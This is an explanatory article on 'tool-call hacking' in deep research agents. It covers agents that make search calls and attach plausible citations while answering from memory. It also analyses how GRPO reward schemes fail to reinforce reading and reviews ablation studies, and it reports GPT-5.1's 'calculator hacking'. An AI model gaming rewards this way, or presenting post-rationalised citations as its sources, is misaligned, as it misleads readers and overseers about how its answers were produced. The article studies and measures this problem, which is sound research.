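# Tool-call hacking in deep research agents: when citations do not show where the answer came from

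## How research agents cite, and what a citation claims

A deep research agent is a language model that searches over many steps, reads the results and writes an answer, usually with citations. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Elicit all offer one. According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to AI tools for scientific work, these agents increasingly share a single loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising. They appeal to readers largely because the citations seem to make the answer checkable. Tool-call hacking undermines that check. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) coined the term in *Proof-of-Use* for agents that earn their training reward with valid tool calls and right answers, while their reasoning does not depend on what the tools return. The citations of such an agent can look correct even though the agent did not use the cited sources to reach its answer.

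Deep research agents grew out of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages relevant to a question and the model answers with those passages in its context. Single-step RAG retrieves passages only once. Ma and colleagues describe deep research as RAG over many rounds, with the model deciding what to look for next. In both cases, the model can also draw on its parametric memory, which is whatever it can state from its weights without retrieved text. Many experiments on citation use single-step RAG, and their results may not carry over to agents.

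### One run of an agent

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce the agent's tools to three: search, fetch and stop. A search returns a ranked list of titles, web addresses and short snippets, and a fetch returns the content of one page. When the agent stops, it writes its answer.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with 8 billion parameters whose code, data and weights are public. The agent's four actions are thinking, calling a tool, answering and citing. The software appends everything the model writes and everything the tools return to a single text, and the model produces each step from the whole text so far.

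The question in this run is how narrow and broad approaches to corporate social responsibility (CSR) reporting differ in their scope and in the stakeholders they address. Before searching, the model writes a plan that already names three reporting standards, AA1000AS, GRI and SASB, and describes GRI as comprehensive with a wide audience and SASB as focused on what matters to investors. The model then queries Google, and the tool returns snippets, each with an identifier. One snippet, from an academic article, includes the remark that the choice between narrow and broad depends partly on normative views about scope and audience. The model reviews the snippets, notes that it still lacks wording from AA1000AS and a contrast between GRI and SASB, and searches for both. Before answering, it counts three searches, writes that a source explicitly defining the two terms would be ideal, and concludes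 that it has enough. In the answer, tags with snippet identifiers follow the claims. For example, the tag after the statement that GRI has a broader audience than SASB points to a snippet from a later search.

That statement appears in the plan before the first search and again in the cited snippet, so we cannot tell from the transcript whether the model took it from the snippet or from parametric memory. There is nothing improper about the plan, since a human analyst would also start from a hunch, and the model did search. But it could have written the same sentence whether the snippet shaped the claim or only supported it afterward.

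Developers often train such agents with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question several times, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training makes the better-rated behaviour more likely. A complete attempt, including its reasoning, tool calls and answer, is called a rollout.

Systems differ in how finely they cite. Shao and colleagues found that the other open trained agents in their comparison gave no citations, and that commercial ones typically linked to a whole web page rather than a snippet. On one set of questions about scientific literature, OpenAI's agent averaged about 80 citations per answer and DR Tulu about 36. The instructions for another agent, in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), require it to support every non-trivial claim with retrieved evidence, wrap the exact claim in a citation tag, and never invent an identifier. Software can check some of these rules, but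 a model can follow all of them and still write the claim from memory.

### Support and provenance

A reader who sees a citation after a statement will usually infer that the cited passage says what the statement says (support) and that the statement came from that passage (provenance). *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses the older names, corroborative and contributive attribution, though its contributive attribution refers mainly to the influence of training documents. For an agent's citation, the provenance question is whether the claim came from a retrieved passage or from parametric memory.

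Worledge and colleagues test support with a simple method from earlier work. They put "According to this source" in front of the statement and ask whether the result holds. The test requires only the statement and the cited passage. In the CSR run, the sentence about GRI and SASB passes. Support is weaker for the sentence saying that a broad approach targets a broader audience. It cites the snippet about normative views, which links the choice of approach to views about audience but doesn't specify which approach goes with which view. Provenance has no such test. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) distinguish whether a source could support a claim from whether it caused the claim, and comparing the two texts answers only the first question.

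Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, join the two requirements in a definition. Let *A* be the set of documents that the model has retrieved, *a* a document and *s* a statement. Citing *a* for *s* is faithful if

- *a* is in *A*,
- *a* supports *s*, and
- *a* causally influenced *s*.

The last condition is the hardest. Wallat and colleagues concede that their definition is somewhat abstract, and they propose necessary conditions that an experimenter could test. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either produce a different statement or reach the same one through other evidence or its own memory. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citation should not change. Allowing the model to reach the same statement another way complicates any experiment, because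 a model may take a fact from a document even though it would have written the same sentence from memory had the document been different. If the answer stays the same after its source is edited, that is therefore evidence against the citation, but not proof.

Their worked example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The model has two documents. Document 1 states that the capital is Berlin, and document 2 praises Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites one or both. Taking each citation separately gives three cases:

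| Case | What the reader sees | Support | Causal influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right for the right reason: the model took the answer from document 1 | Berlin [1] | Yes | Yes |
| Right but post-rationalised: the model answered from memory, then found a document that agrees | Berlin [1] | Yes | No |
| Post-rationalised and wrong: the model answered from memory, then cited a document that merely contains the word | Berlin [2] | No | No |

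A post-rationalised citation is one attached to a claim that did not come from the cited passage. Anyone who opens document 2 can see that the nightlife citation is post-rationalised. For document 1, a faithful citation and a post-rationalised one would be identical text, so a reader cannot tell which it is. Wallat and colleagues also allow for the reverse failure, where a document influenced the answer but does not contain the statement.

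### Three ways to produce a citation

How likely a citation is to be faithful depends heavily on when the system chooses it. Some systems answer first and look for sources afterwards. Others retrieve documents, answer with those in view, and then run a separate search for sources to cite. Wallat and colleagues call both procedures unfaithful by design, because they choose citations independently of how the answer arose. When the model has read documents before answering, the later search may find one that shaped the answer, so a few of these citations could meet all three conditions, but only by chance.

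The remaining option is for the model to produce citation markers as it writes each sentence, as DR Tulu does. These citations can be faithful, but they are not guaranteed to be. An experiment by Wallat and colleagues on one commercial RAG model suggested that post-rationalisation is common even with this method.

One family of techniques adds citations after the answer is written but still aims to show where the answer came from. *C²-Cite* (2026), whose own method cites during writing, describes these techniques. They trace the finished answer back to its sources through the model's internal signals, such as hidden states or attention patterns, rather than searching for a page that agrees with it.

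It is hard to say how common each procedure is. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of evidence-based text generation, found that 58% of the approaches using external evidence retrieve it before the model writes and 18% do so afterward. But the survey sorts approaches by when they retrieve evidence, so the 58% may well include both systems that cite while writing and systems that attach sources later.

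Scoring citations on support alone can favor procedures that cannot be faithful. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared citing during writing with adding or checking citations after a draft. They used four datasets, mostly with one 8-billion-parameter model and without an agent's search loop. Two expert annotators found that the sources backed every claim in 78% of outputs with late citations and 69% of outputs with citations made during writing. Late citation also covered more of the reference sources on every dataset. Saxena and colleagues therefore recommend late citation as the default for high-stakes uses, and citing during writing where precision is critical. Their conclusion is reasonable on the measures they used, but none of those measures tests whether the claims came from the cited sources.

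Van Dort and Heuss looked inside a model for problems with citing while writing. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short factual questions and ran each one twice, once with a single document containing the answer and once with a single irrelevant document. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other and measured how far this moved the model towards opening a citation bracket instead of ending the sentence. With "What is the capital of Uganda?", the word "Uganda" in the question was one of the influential positions. Swapping the activation there was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question is identical in both runs. Apparently the activation carried information that the name also occurs in the document. The activation at the answer word was not among the strongest influences, though one would expect it to be if the citation followed from the answer.

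They conclude that the decision to cite relies heavily on matching names and may run in parallel with answering. The second point is uncertain because they did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they could not measure how far the two processes overlap. They also tested only one small model with one document, and the results may not hold for an agent with dozens of snippets.

### Other ways for a citation to fail

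Several better-known faults are easy to confuse with post-rationalisation. A model may invent a source, as early chatbots without retrieval often did, and a dead link exposes this. It may misread a source or attribute to one document what appears in another, which a reader can discover by checking the cited passage. Or a real source may contain false information. The answer is then wrong, but the citation is correct and can even be faithful. For example, if document 1 had wrongly given Bonn as the answer and the model had repeated it from there, "Bonn [1]" would satisfy all three conditions.

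Yu and colleagues list two related errors that agents make. In observation neglect, an agent retrieves relevant information but fails to use it. In synthesis hallucination, it writes claims that are weakly grounded in its sources, often filling a gap in a report from parametric memory. If the agent then cites a source that does not support such a claim, a support check will catch the problem. A post-rationalised citation of a correct answer passes all these checks, because the link works and the passage agrees with the answer.

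### Why provenance matters when the answer is right

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) argue in *Cited but Unused*, a study of single-step RAG, that even when an answer is right and the cited passage agrees with it, the citation can lead the reader to evidence that cannot confirm the claim. When a system picks its citation after writing the answer, the two agree because the system chose the passage to match.

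Suppose a model can correctly answer 90 out of 100 questions from memory. An agent that writes from its sources could correct the other ten, because the pages it reads may contradict what it remembers. An agent that writes from memory and then looks for pages that agree gives up that chance, and for a common misconception it may well find a page that repeats the error. In the worst case, the reader receives 100 answers, each with a source that agrees, and can't use that agreement to tell which ten are wrong.

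This argument has a limit, because someone who opens the passage, sees that it comes from a competent authority and reads it properly has real evidence, whatever the model did. The readers misled are those who don't open it and infer from the citation that the model searched and found its answer there. When an answer has 80 citations, most readers probably do this for most of them. Van Dort and Heuss describe a medical system that is asked about drug interactions, recalls an answer from training and attaches a document that happens to confirm it. If the guidance has changed since training, a model that reads its sources can report the new advice, while one that answers from memory can repeat the old advice and cite an old page that still supports it.

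## Why rewards for valid calls and right answers do not require reading

An agent that recalls an answer and then attaches a matching page can do very well in training. Developers of search agents commonly score two things about a rollout: whether the output has the required form, and whether the final answer is right. Ma and colleagues write this reward as

R = λ × R_format + (1 − λ) × R_answer

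The format reward, R_format, covers features such as closed tags and well-formed tool calls. The outcome reward, R_answer, depends on how well the final answer matches a reference answer. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. Software can compute both terms without opening any search results.

Actual systems do not all follow the formula. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to search a copy of Wikipedia. A rollout scored 1 if its answer matched the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. There was no format reward because the model already kept to the format, so the formula fits only with λ = 0. *DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent on the live web and used a penalty instead of a weighted sum. A rollout with a format error scored −1, and any other scored the F1 of its answer, which measures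 word overlap with the reference. If the reference is "Berlin", the answer "Berlin, Germany" scores 0.67 under F1 and 0 under exact match. Neither reward includes a term for citations.

### A form of reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a system scores highly on its training measure without doing what its designers wanted. Ma and colleagues (October 2025, revised January 2026) define tool-call hacking as a form of reward hacking in which an agent earns high rewards for format and answers, but its stepwise reasoning and actions do not causally depend on what the tools return. They connect this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once someone optimises hard for the measure. Here the goal is an answer drawn from evidence, and the measure is a valid call plus a right answer.

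The definition of tool-call hacking does not require intent, although the word "hacking" suggests it. If some high-scoring rollouts contain a search that had no effect on the answer, training reinforces that search along with everything else in those rollouts.

An agent is tool-call hacking when it makes the call and then reasons as it would have without the result. Answering from memory without a call is not hacking in itself. The Search-R1 prompt allowed the model to search if it lacked some knowledge and to answer directly otherwise, so a model that answers "Berlin" without searching has followed its instructions.

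Ma and colleagues name two signs of tool-call hacking. The first is that the reasoning or the answer stays the same when the returned content changes meaningfully, which nearly restates the definition. The second is that the agent falls into a narrow pattern of calls. When they retrained DeepResearcher with a larger set of tools, web search made up 94.6% of its calls and web browsing, which reads the pages themselves, only 3.2%. The second sign is much weaker evidence, because an agent that never opens a page may still take its answers from the search snippets, and one that spreads its calls evenly over four tools may ignore everything they return.

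### Scoring a rollout against its peers

DeepResearcher and Ma and colleagues' own agent both learned through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that first appeared in the 2024 paper DeepSeekMath. The rollouts for one question form a group, 16 in DeepResearcher and 8 in Ma and colleagues' runs. If rollout *i* earns reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

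A positive advantage makes the text of the rollout more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage compares a rollout only with other attempts at the same question.

Suppose λ is 0.2 and the agent makes eight attempts at a question, all in valid format. A right answer scores 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 and a wrong one scores 0.2. In three attempts the agent reads the search results and answers correctly, in three it searches but answers correctly from memory, and in two it answers incorrectly. The mean score is 0.8 and the standard deviation is about 0.35.

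| Rollouts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 that read and are right | 1.0 | +0.58 |
| 3 that recall and are right | 1.0 | +0.58 |
| 2 that are wrong | 0.2 | −1.73 |

Training strengthens all six right rollouts equally. (The standard deviation here divides by the group size, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Dividing by one less gives +0.54, again for all six.)

Changing λ would not help. When every rollout has valid format, λ adds the same amount to all eight rewards and shrinks the gap between right and wrong answers by a constant factor. The advantage formula cancels both effects. With Search-R1's reward, where λ is 0, the advantages would still be +0.58 and −1.73.

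GRPO in its usual form also gives the same advantage to every token the model wrote in a rollout. When the final answer is right, a search query that contributed nothing gets as much credit as the sentence that settled the question. Both teams exclude the text returned by the tools from the update, so that the model does not learn to write search results itself. The model can still read that text and act on it.

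Jin and colleagues also tried GRPO, but their default was PPO, an older method that compares a rollout with a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of with other rollouts for the same question. Both methods used the same exact-match reward, so PPO provided no more information than GRPO about whether the agent had read its sources.

The table does not show whether the two wrong answers came from recall or from reading, and over a long training run that matters. If both came from recall, the five rollouts that recalled average −0.35, the three that read average +0.58, and training reinforces reading. If both came from misread pages, the averages swap and training reinforces recall. So GRPO scores two right answers the same wherever they came from, but it reinforces whichever approach is right more often.

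### Questions that memory cannot answer

Now suppose that memory fails. Three rollouts read and answer correctly, while five answer from memory and are wrong. The mean reward falls to 0.5, and the advantage is about +1.29 for the rollouts that read and −0.77 for those that recall. Training now strongly favours reading under the same reward, because only the rollouts that read were right.

If reading gives the right answer with probability *q* and recall gives it with probability *p*, the expected reward for reading exceeds that for recall by (1 − λ)(*q* − *p*). For a question about an obscure report, *p* may be near 0, and the pressure to read is strong. For a question about the capital of Germany, *p* and *q* are both near 1, and there is almost no pressure. If the search engine returns misleading pages, *q* can drop below *p*, and training favours recall.

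When all eight rollouts answer a question correctly, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The question then does nothing to correct a model that already habitually searches and ignores the results. *OR Else* (2026) makes the related point that GRPO's estimates are less informative when the rewards in a group are less diverse.

How strongly training encourages reading therefore depends on how many training questions the model cannot answer from memory, so tool-call hacking should occur mainly on facts that the model already knows. A model loses no reward by reading when it is unsure and answering from memory when it is sure, so trained agents may still read. Jin and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter model trained with search against one trained by reinforcement learning without it. On the two benchmarks whose training questions they used, the model without search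 got 30% and 24% right, and the model with search got 48% and 43%. Most of the extra right answers presumably came from reading.

Zheng and colleagues anticipated the problem. Before training, they sampled ten answers to each candidate question from the base model without search, and dropped the question if any answer contained the reference answer. This filter makes sense given the argument above, because it removes the questions where *p* is high. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*, also left out the easiest questions, but they measured difficulty with a search tool available, so their filter could not distinguish what the model knew from what it could easily find.

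Even the stricter filter leaves in some questions that the model can answer from memory. A question it recalls correctly one time in twenty has about a 60% chance of surviving ten tries. Recall may also improve during training. In Jin and colleagues' tests, reinforcement learning without search raised one model's score from 13% to 27% on the first of those benchmarks, although part of that gain may come from learning to phrase answers the way exact-match scoring requires. The filter also covers only training questions, and after release users will ask about many things the model already knows. We can't tell from the rewards alone whether a habit of reading learned on unfamiliar questions carries over to familiar ones.

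### Why an agent would make a call it does not use

None of this explains why an agent that knows the answer would search at all. Format rules are usually not enough to make it search, since they apply to the calls it makes but don't require it to make any.

Sometimes the reward is for the call itself. Song and colleagues trained in two stages. In the first, a rollout received 0.5 for making at least one retrieval call, 0.5 for correct format, and nothing for its answer, so a correctly formatted rollout could earn full marks by searching for anything at all. This stage was meant to teach the model to call the tool before it learned to solve questions, and it was short, with 350 questions against more than 8,000 in the second. In the second stage they dropped the reward for calls and scored answers by F1, with a penalty of 2 for bad format. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based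 Agentic Search* (2025) lists other rewards for searching, including one in ReZero for each retried search, provided the format is valid.

Imitation can have the same effect. Before reinforcement learning, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned their own agent on GPT-5 transcripts, keeping only those with three to ten steps. A model that learns from such examples will tend to search more than once, even for questions it could answer immediately. Prompts that demand a citation for every claim, like those in *DEEPRUBRIC*, also force the agent to search, because it needs an identifier to cite.

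Once the model makes calls often, giving every token equal credit helps to keep it making them. Jin and colleagues found that Search-R1 searched more often as training went on, and took this as a sign that it was learning to use the search engine. The reward rose over the same period, so they are probably right for many questions. But the count of searches also includes those that came before the answer without supplying it.

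OpenAI found a related fault in a deployed model, GPT-5.1. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* as a new form of reward hacking, which they call "calculator hacking". The explanation of its cause is second-hand, from a forum post in which a user, Jayjader, quotes OpenAI. According to the quoted text, a training bug rewarded superficial use of the web tool, and the model came to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. For the later GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues measured a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 turns in a filtered sample of ChatGPT traffic. Calculator hacking does not quite meet Ma and colleagues' definition of tool-call hacking, since the model may well have used the result of the calculation. If the quoted explanation is accurate, though, rewarding tool calls led the model to make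 calls that did no research.

### What a cost per call would change

A developer could instead penalize each call. In the first group of eight, suppose the penalty is 0.05 and only the three rollouts that read make a call. A correct answer then earns 0.95 with reading and 1 from recall, and the advantages become about +0.50 for reading and +0.65 for recall. The penalty removes the unused call, but it also favours memory over reading. On the question that memory cannot answer, the penalty has no effect, and reading still gets +1.29 and recall −0.77. This is because, when a group has only two levels of reward, the advantages depend on how many rollouts are at each level and not on the distance between the levels.

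The charge has its largest effect on questions the model always gets right. Suppose all eight rollouts are right, and four of them searched. Their rewards differ only by the 0.05 charge, but dividing by the standard deviation turns that difference into advantages of −1 for searching and +1 for not searching. A charge of 0.01 would give the same advantages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that this normalisation produces larger advantages on questions where the scores vary little. A small bonus for searching would reverse the signs, so a slight preference for calls in the reward could build a strong habit of searching for things the model already knows.

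Agents can make fewer calls without losing accuracy. On one benchmark, the system in *R1-Searcher++* (2025), whose training includes a mechanism for memorising retrieved knowledge, was slightly more accurate than Search-R1 while averaging 1.4 searches per question to Search-R1's 3.1. This suggests that Search-R1 made some unnecessary searches, but it doesn't show whether either system read what it found. A penalty per call is also a weak deterrent for an agent that has to cite, because the agent still needs one search to get an identifier.

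### Code and mathematics tools

Ma and colleagues limit their claim to retrieval. They argue that the output of code or mathematics tools goes directly into the final answer, and a failure is visible as a wrong value or an error, whereas retrieved text affects the answer through steps of interpretation that are harder to observe. They support this contrast only by argument, since they did not test code or mathematics tools.

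The mathematics agents in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) call tools and are trained with the same kind of reward. A rule-based verifier gives each rollout one score, and training compares the scores within a group. Suppose a model works out without the tool that 17 × 23 is 391, runs the multiplication in code anyway, and answers 391. It gets the same reward as a model that relied on the code, and someone reading the two transcripts may be unable to tell which model did so.

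Models can answer typical search questions from memory more often than typical calculations. A model is very unlikely to have seen the product of two particular eight-digit numbers in training, so *p* is close to 0 and training favours using the tool, just as it does for obscure facts. It is also easier to notice when an agent ignores a calculation. If the code prints 391 and the agent answers 389, the mismatch is obvious, whereas ten search results may contradict one another and support several answers. These are differences of degree, however. An agent can call a tool and ignore the result as easily for simple arithmetic as for the capital of Germany, and this morning's election result is about as hard to get without the tool as a long multiplication.

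### Why checking the citation leaves the gap open

The simplest citation check that could be added to the reward tests whether each cited source exists. One term in Ma and colleagues' own method does this by looking for each cited identifier in the tool's output. This catches invented sources, but the model can still copy an identifier from its context without using the passage.

In a stricter version, a second model judges whether the cited passage supports the answer. With the two documents about Berlin, this check would reject a citation of the one about nightlife. If passing the check adds 0.5 to the reward in the first group of eight, the three rollouts that read cite the document that names the capital, and each scores 1.5. The three that answered from memory then search the results for support, cite the same document because it supports their answer, and also score 1.5. If the two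 wrong answers get no bonus, the advantages are still +0.58 and −1.73.

The stricter check helps somewhat. A recalled answer loses the bonus if no retrieved page supports it, and the model has to process both documents to choose the right one, which is a kind of reading. But the passage then determines the citation without influencing the claim. Supporting pages are also easiest to find for well-documented facts, which a model is most likely to know already.

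Like a human reader, the judge cannot distinguish a passage the agent used to reach its answer from one that supports the answer but was cited afterwards. To reward reading, a developer has to find out what the agent would have done with a different passage, so Ma and colleagues also alter the cited text during training.

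## Removing the documents an answer should need

If an agent takes its answers from the pages it retrieves, it should stop giving those answers when the pages are removed. Testing this is a form of ablation, which means removing one part of a system and running it again to see what changes. An experimenter can delete one passage to test a single citation, or every supporting document to see how far the agent depends on search.

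### What removal can prove

If an agent gives the same answer after a document is removed, the agent did not need that document but may still have used it when it was available. For example, an agent can copy "Berlin" from a page even if it could have given that answer from memory.

Losing the answer is more informative, but the experimenter then has to check that nothing else changed, because a search engine replaces a deleted page with the next-best pages, which may mislead the agent.

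Two measurements help with this. Closed-book accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly with all tools removed, and it estimates what parametric memory can supply. Evidence-blocked search leaves the search tool working normally, but over a collection from which the experimenter has removed every document that supports the answer. Different accounts of what an agent is doing predict different scores:

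| Account | Ordinary search compared with closed-book | Blocked search compared with closed-book |
|---|---|---|
| Unused retrieval: the agent searches, then answers from memory whatever comes back | About equal | About equal |
| Memory checked by search: the agent proposes answers from memory and keeps one only if a page agrees | Higher, if pages help it choose among its guesses | Well below |
| Discovery: the agent finds the answer in the pages | Higher | About equal if it falls back on memory, near zero if it reports only what it has found |

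A blocked score near zero is therefore ambiguous. The agent may only check its own guesses, or it may find its answers in pages and decline to answer without them. To tell which, we also need to know where its candidate answers came from.

### How much agents can answer without searching

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports both measurements for general-purpose models running in a shared search framework. The study did not train the models or examine their rewards, so its results describe the agents' behavior but do not explain how it arose. Its main test is BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that chain obscure clues together and normally require long browsing.

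With every tool removed, six models scored between 20.4% and 62.0% across four benchmarks, with an average of 38.9%. The highest score on BrowseComp was 44.5%, from MiniMax M2.5. These are pass@4 scores, which count a question as solved if any of four attempts is right. If MiniMax got each solved question right only once, it was right in 11% of its attempts. The prompt also told the models to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain and commit to it. The 44.5% is therefore the share of questions MiniMax could answer from memory at least once in four tries when encouraged to guess, which is higher than the share it could answer reliably. A right answer also doesn't show that the question was in the model's training data, because broad knowledge may be enough to work out the answer from the clues.

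Adding tools raised MiniMax's score by 28.5 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 49.4. Their final scores were close, at about 73% and 70%, which obscures the fact that MiniMax could answer more than twice as many of the questions without tools. The gains rule out the simplest version of unused retrieval, in which searching contributes nothing to any answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, the gains were only 5.8 points for MiniMax and 9.0 for Kimi K2.6.

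On older questions, search may add almost nothing to a strong model's accuracy. In *Think Big, Search Small*, Cai, Zhao and Li (2026) ran two models without retrieval on 3,869 questions from five sets published between 2018 and 2023, after dropping 256 questions that their main agent answered without searching. DeepSeek gave an exactly matching answer to 36.7% of the remaining questions from memory, while a search agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 37.2%. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 18.6% without search and 31.4% with it. Cai and colleagues do not specify which DeepSeek version they ran without retrieval, so the half-point gap is only approximate.

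On these questions, search adds an average of about 13 points to Qwen3-32B's recall and almost nothing to DeepSeek's. Training a strong model on similar questions would therefore give it little incentive to read what it finds, though the same questions might work well for a weaker model.

### Searching a collection without the answers

Removing every supporting page from the live web is impossible, so *LiveBrowseComp* ran its blocking experiment on BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 of the BrowseComp questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Annotators have marked the documents that are evidence for each answer. Among these are the gold documents, which are enough to derive the answer. The collection also contains irrelevant documents and "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help. The experiment removed all the evidence documents, including the gold ones, and left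 the rest searchable.

| Model | Closed-book pass@4 | Evidence-blocked pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did worse with a search tool that could not find the answer than with no tool. (The same work also gives DeepSeek's closed-book score as 20.4%, but the difference is too small to matter.) Pass@4 scoring does not explain the average drop. Even if every closed-book success came in only one of four attempts, the average closed-book attempt would be right 6.5% of the time, while the average attempt with the blocked search tool is right at most 6.2% of the time.

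This shows that agents do not simply ignore what they retrieve. If an agent's reasoning did not depend on its search results, it would give the same answer whether or not the supporting documents were there. The blocked score, between 2% and 9%, is therefore a rough ceiling on how many of these questions a model answers by tool-call hacking. The ceiling applies only to hard questions with obscure answers, not to the familiar facts on which tool-call hacking is most likely.

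The collapse fits much better with an agent that uses search to check what it remembers. Suppose such an agent recalls a name, finds a page that confirms it, and cites the page. It would have dropped the name without the page, so the page causally influenced the claim, as Wallat and colleagues' definition of a faithful citation requires, even though the name came from memory. Removing the page cannot distinguish this agent from one that first found the name there, because both lose the answer.

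### Where the queries came from

To find where the candidates came from, *LiveBrowseComp* traced the key information in each query to its first appearance. A query counted as model-originated if that information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and as retrieval-originated if it first appeared in a search result. For every model, more than half of the queries were model-originated, and the share rose above 60% in later rounds. If an agent were mainly following leads from its searches, this share should fall, because the agent has more retrieved text to draw on in later rounds.

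The measure is biased, though, because it counts some queries as the model's own when they came from its reading. For example, a model may read two pages, infer a name that appears in neither, and search for it. Forming hypotheses is also a normal part of research, and a model can still use pages to decide among them.

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a question that gives clues about a state, including its population growth, the year its governor married and the height of its capitol. The state is Idaho, and the answer is its state bird, the mountain bluebird. Kimi K2.6 tested candidate states and capitals against the clues, including Austin, Olympia, Sacramento and Phoenix, and arrived at Idaho after 37 searches. Most of those names probably came from memory, but the model used the pages it found to rule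 out the wrong ones. GLM 5.1 also used its 38 searches to check its own ideas, but it settled on Uttarakhand in India, explained away the clues that did not fit, and answered with a Himalayan bird.

*LiveBrowseComp* also measured how often agents used the supporting evidence they retrieved. A retrieval counted as used if the evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. The rates were 24.7% for GLM 5.1, 30.8% for MiniMax M2.5, 31.5% for Kimi K2.5 and 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2.

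These figures may understate how much agents use documents, because an agent may return to a document after more than three rounds or draw on it without mentioning it. Agents also retrieve the same evidence repeatedly and have no reason to discuss a page each time it reappears. In runs by Liu and colleagues on the same collection, 20–29% of search episodes returned only evidence the agent had already seen. However, a mention does not prove influence, since a model can quote a passage to support something it had already decided.

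### Other explanations for the collapse

Besides agents seeking confirmation and failing to get it, one possible cause of the fall from 26.1% to 6.2% is distraction. Removing the supporting documents moves the hard negatives up the rankings, so the agent's searches return mostly near misses. *LiveBrowseComp* acknowledges that these results may lead an agent that knows the right answer to abandon it for a plausible wrong one.

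Some agents may also have abstained. The closed-book prompt demanded a guess, whereas the default prompt for search agents told them to "avoid unsupported speculation" and to answer when they had collected enough information. An agent that remembers the answer, finds no support and says so has arguably followed its instructions, but it scores zero, the same as for a wrong answer. The prompt's wording cannot explain everything, because the Kimi models had a different prompt and the lowest blocked scores.

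Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) provide direct evidence in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* that unhelpful text makes some models stop guessing. They asked four open-weight models the BrowseComp-Plus questions closed-book and kept the questions each model got wrong. They then asked those questions again with passages in the model's context but no search tool. When the passages were on topic but lacked the answer, Gemma-4-31B abstained on 383 of about 540 questions, although it had answered all of them closed-book. Across all versions of the prompt, the abstention rate with such passages was 58% for Gemma, 42% for Qwen3.5-35B, 32% for gpt-oss-120b and under 1% for Nemotron-3-Nano.

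We can't apply those rates to the blocking experiment because it used none of the same models. The remembered answers here were also all wrong, so abstaining was an improvement. We don't know whether Gemma would withhold a correct answer as readily, but a model that can't distinguish its correct guesses from its wrong ones might well do so.

Agents may also run out of context. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, which removed nothing from the collection, search snippets filled 66–85% of the agents' context, and incorrect runs lasted about two to three times as long as correct ones. Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent built for this kind of task, ended 38% of its runs without an answer, mostly because its context overflowed. Blocked searches presumably run long too. *LiveBrowseComp* asked for a final answer after 250 steps or 256,000 tokens, so an agent that reached the limit could still answer,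 though from a context full of unhelpful text. Running out of context is unlikely to be the main reason DeepSeek V4 Pro lost about two thirds of its closed-book score under blocking, since it failed to finish only 0.7% of its runs in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

Distraction and abstention both mean that the agent responded to what it retrieved, so neither explanation fits the idea that agents ignore their results. Exhaustion could partly fit it, because irrelevant text fills the context whether or not the model attends to it. A cleaner experiment would also remove the hard negatives, give the same instructions on guessing in both conditions, and count abstentions separately from wrong answers. Until someone runs it, the collapse is good evidence that retrieval affects answers, but only moderate evidence that agents mainly use retrieval to check their memory.

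### Questions too recent to remember

An experimenter can also leave the documents available and test the model on facts it is unlikely to have memorized. *LiveBrowseComp* does this with a benchmark of 335 questions, each depending on a fact published in the 90 days before its construction. The facts come from six regularly updated sources covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. Filters excluded widely reported events because a model might pick those up through late training. In one example, the model must name a film by two production companies, one of them named after a budgeting method from the 1970s. The answer is an eight-minute documentary released in March 2026.

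Every model tested scored below 2% without tools. With search, the 11 models averaged between 28.0% (MiniMax M2.5) and 43.2% (GPT-5.4) over four attempts. Nearly all of those right answers must have depended on something the agents found, so agents do discover answers when their memory is of little use. They also searched differently than on BrowseComp, where they finished a noticeable cluster of questions in very few turns, as one would expect if they already suspected the answer. That cluster largely disappeared on the new questions.

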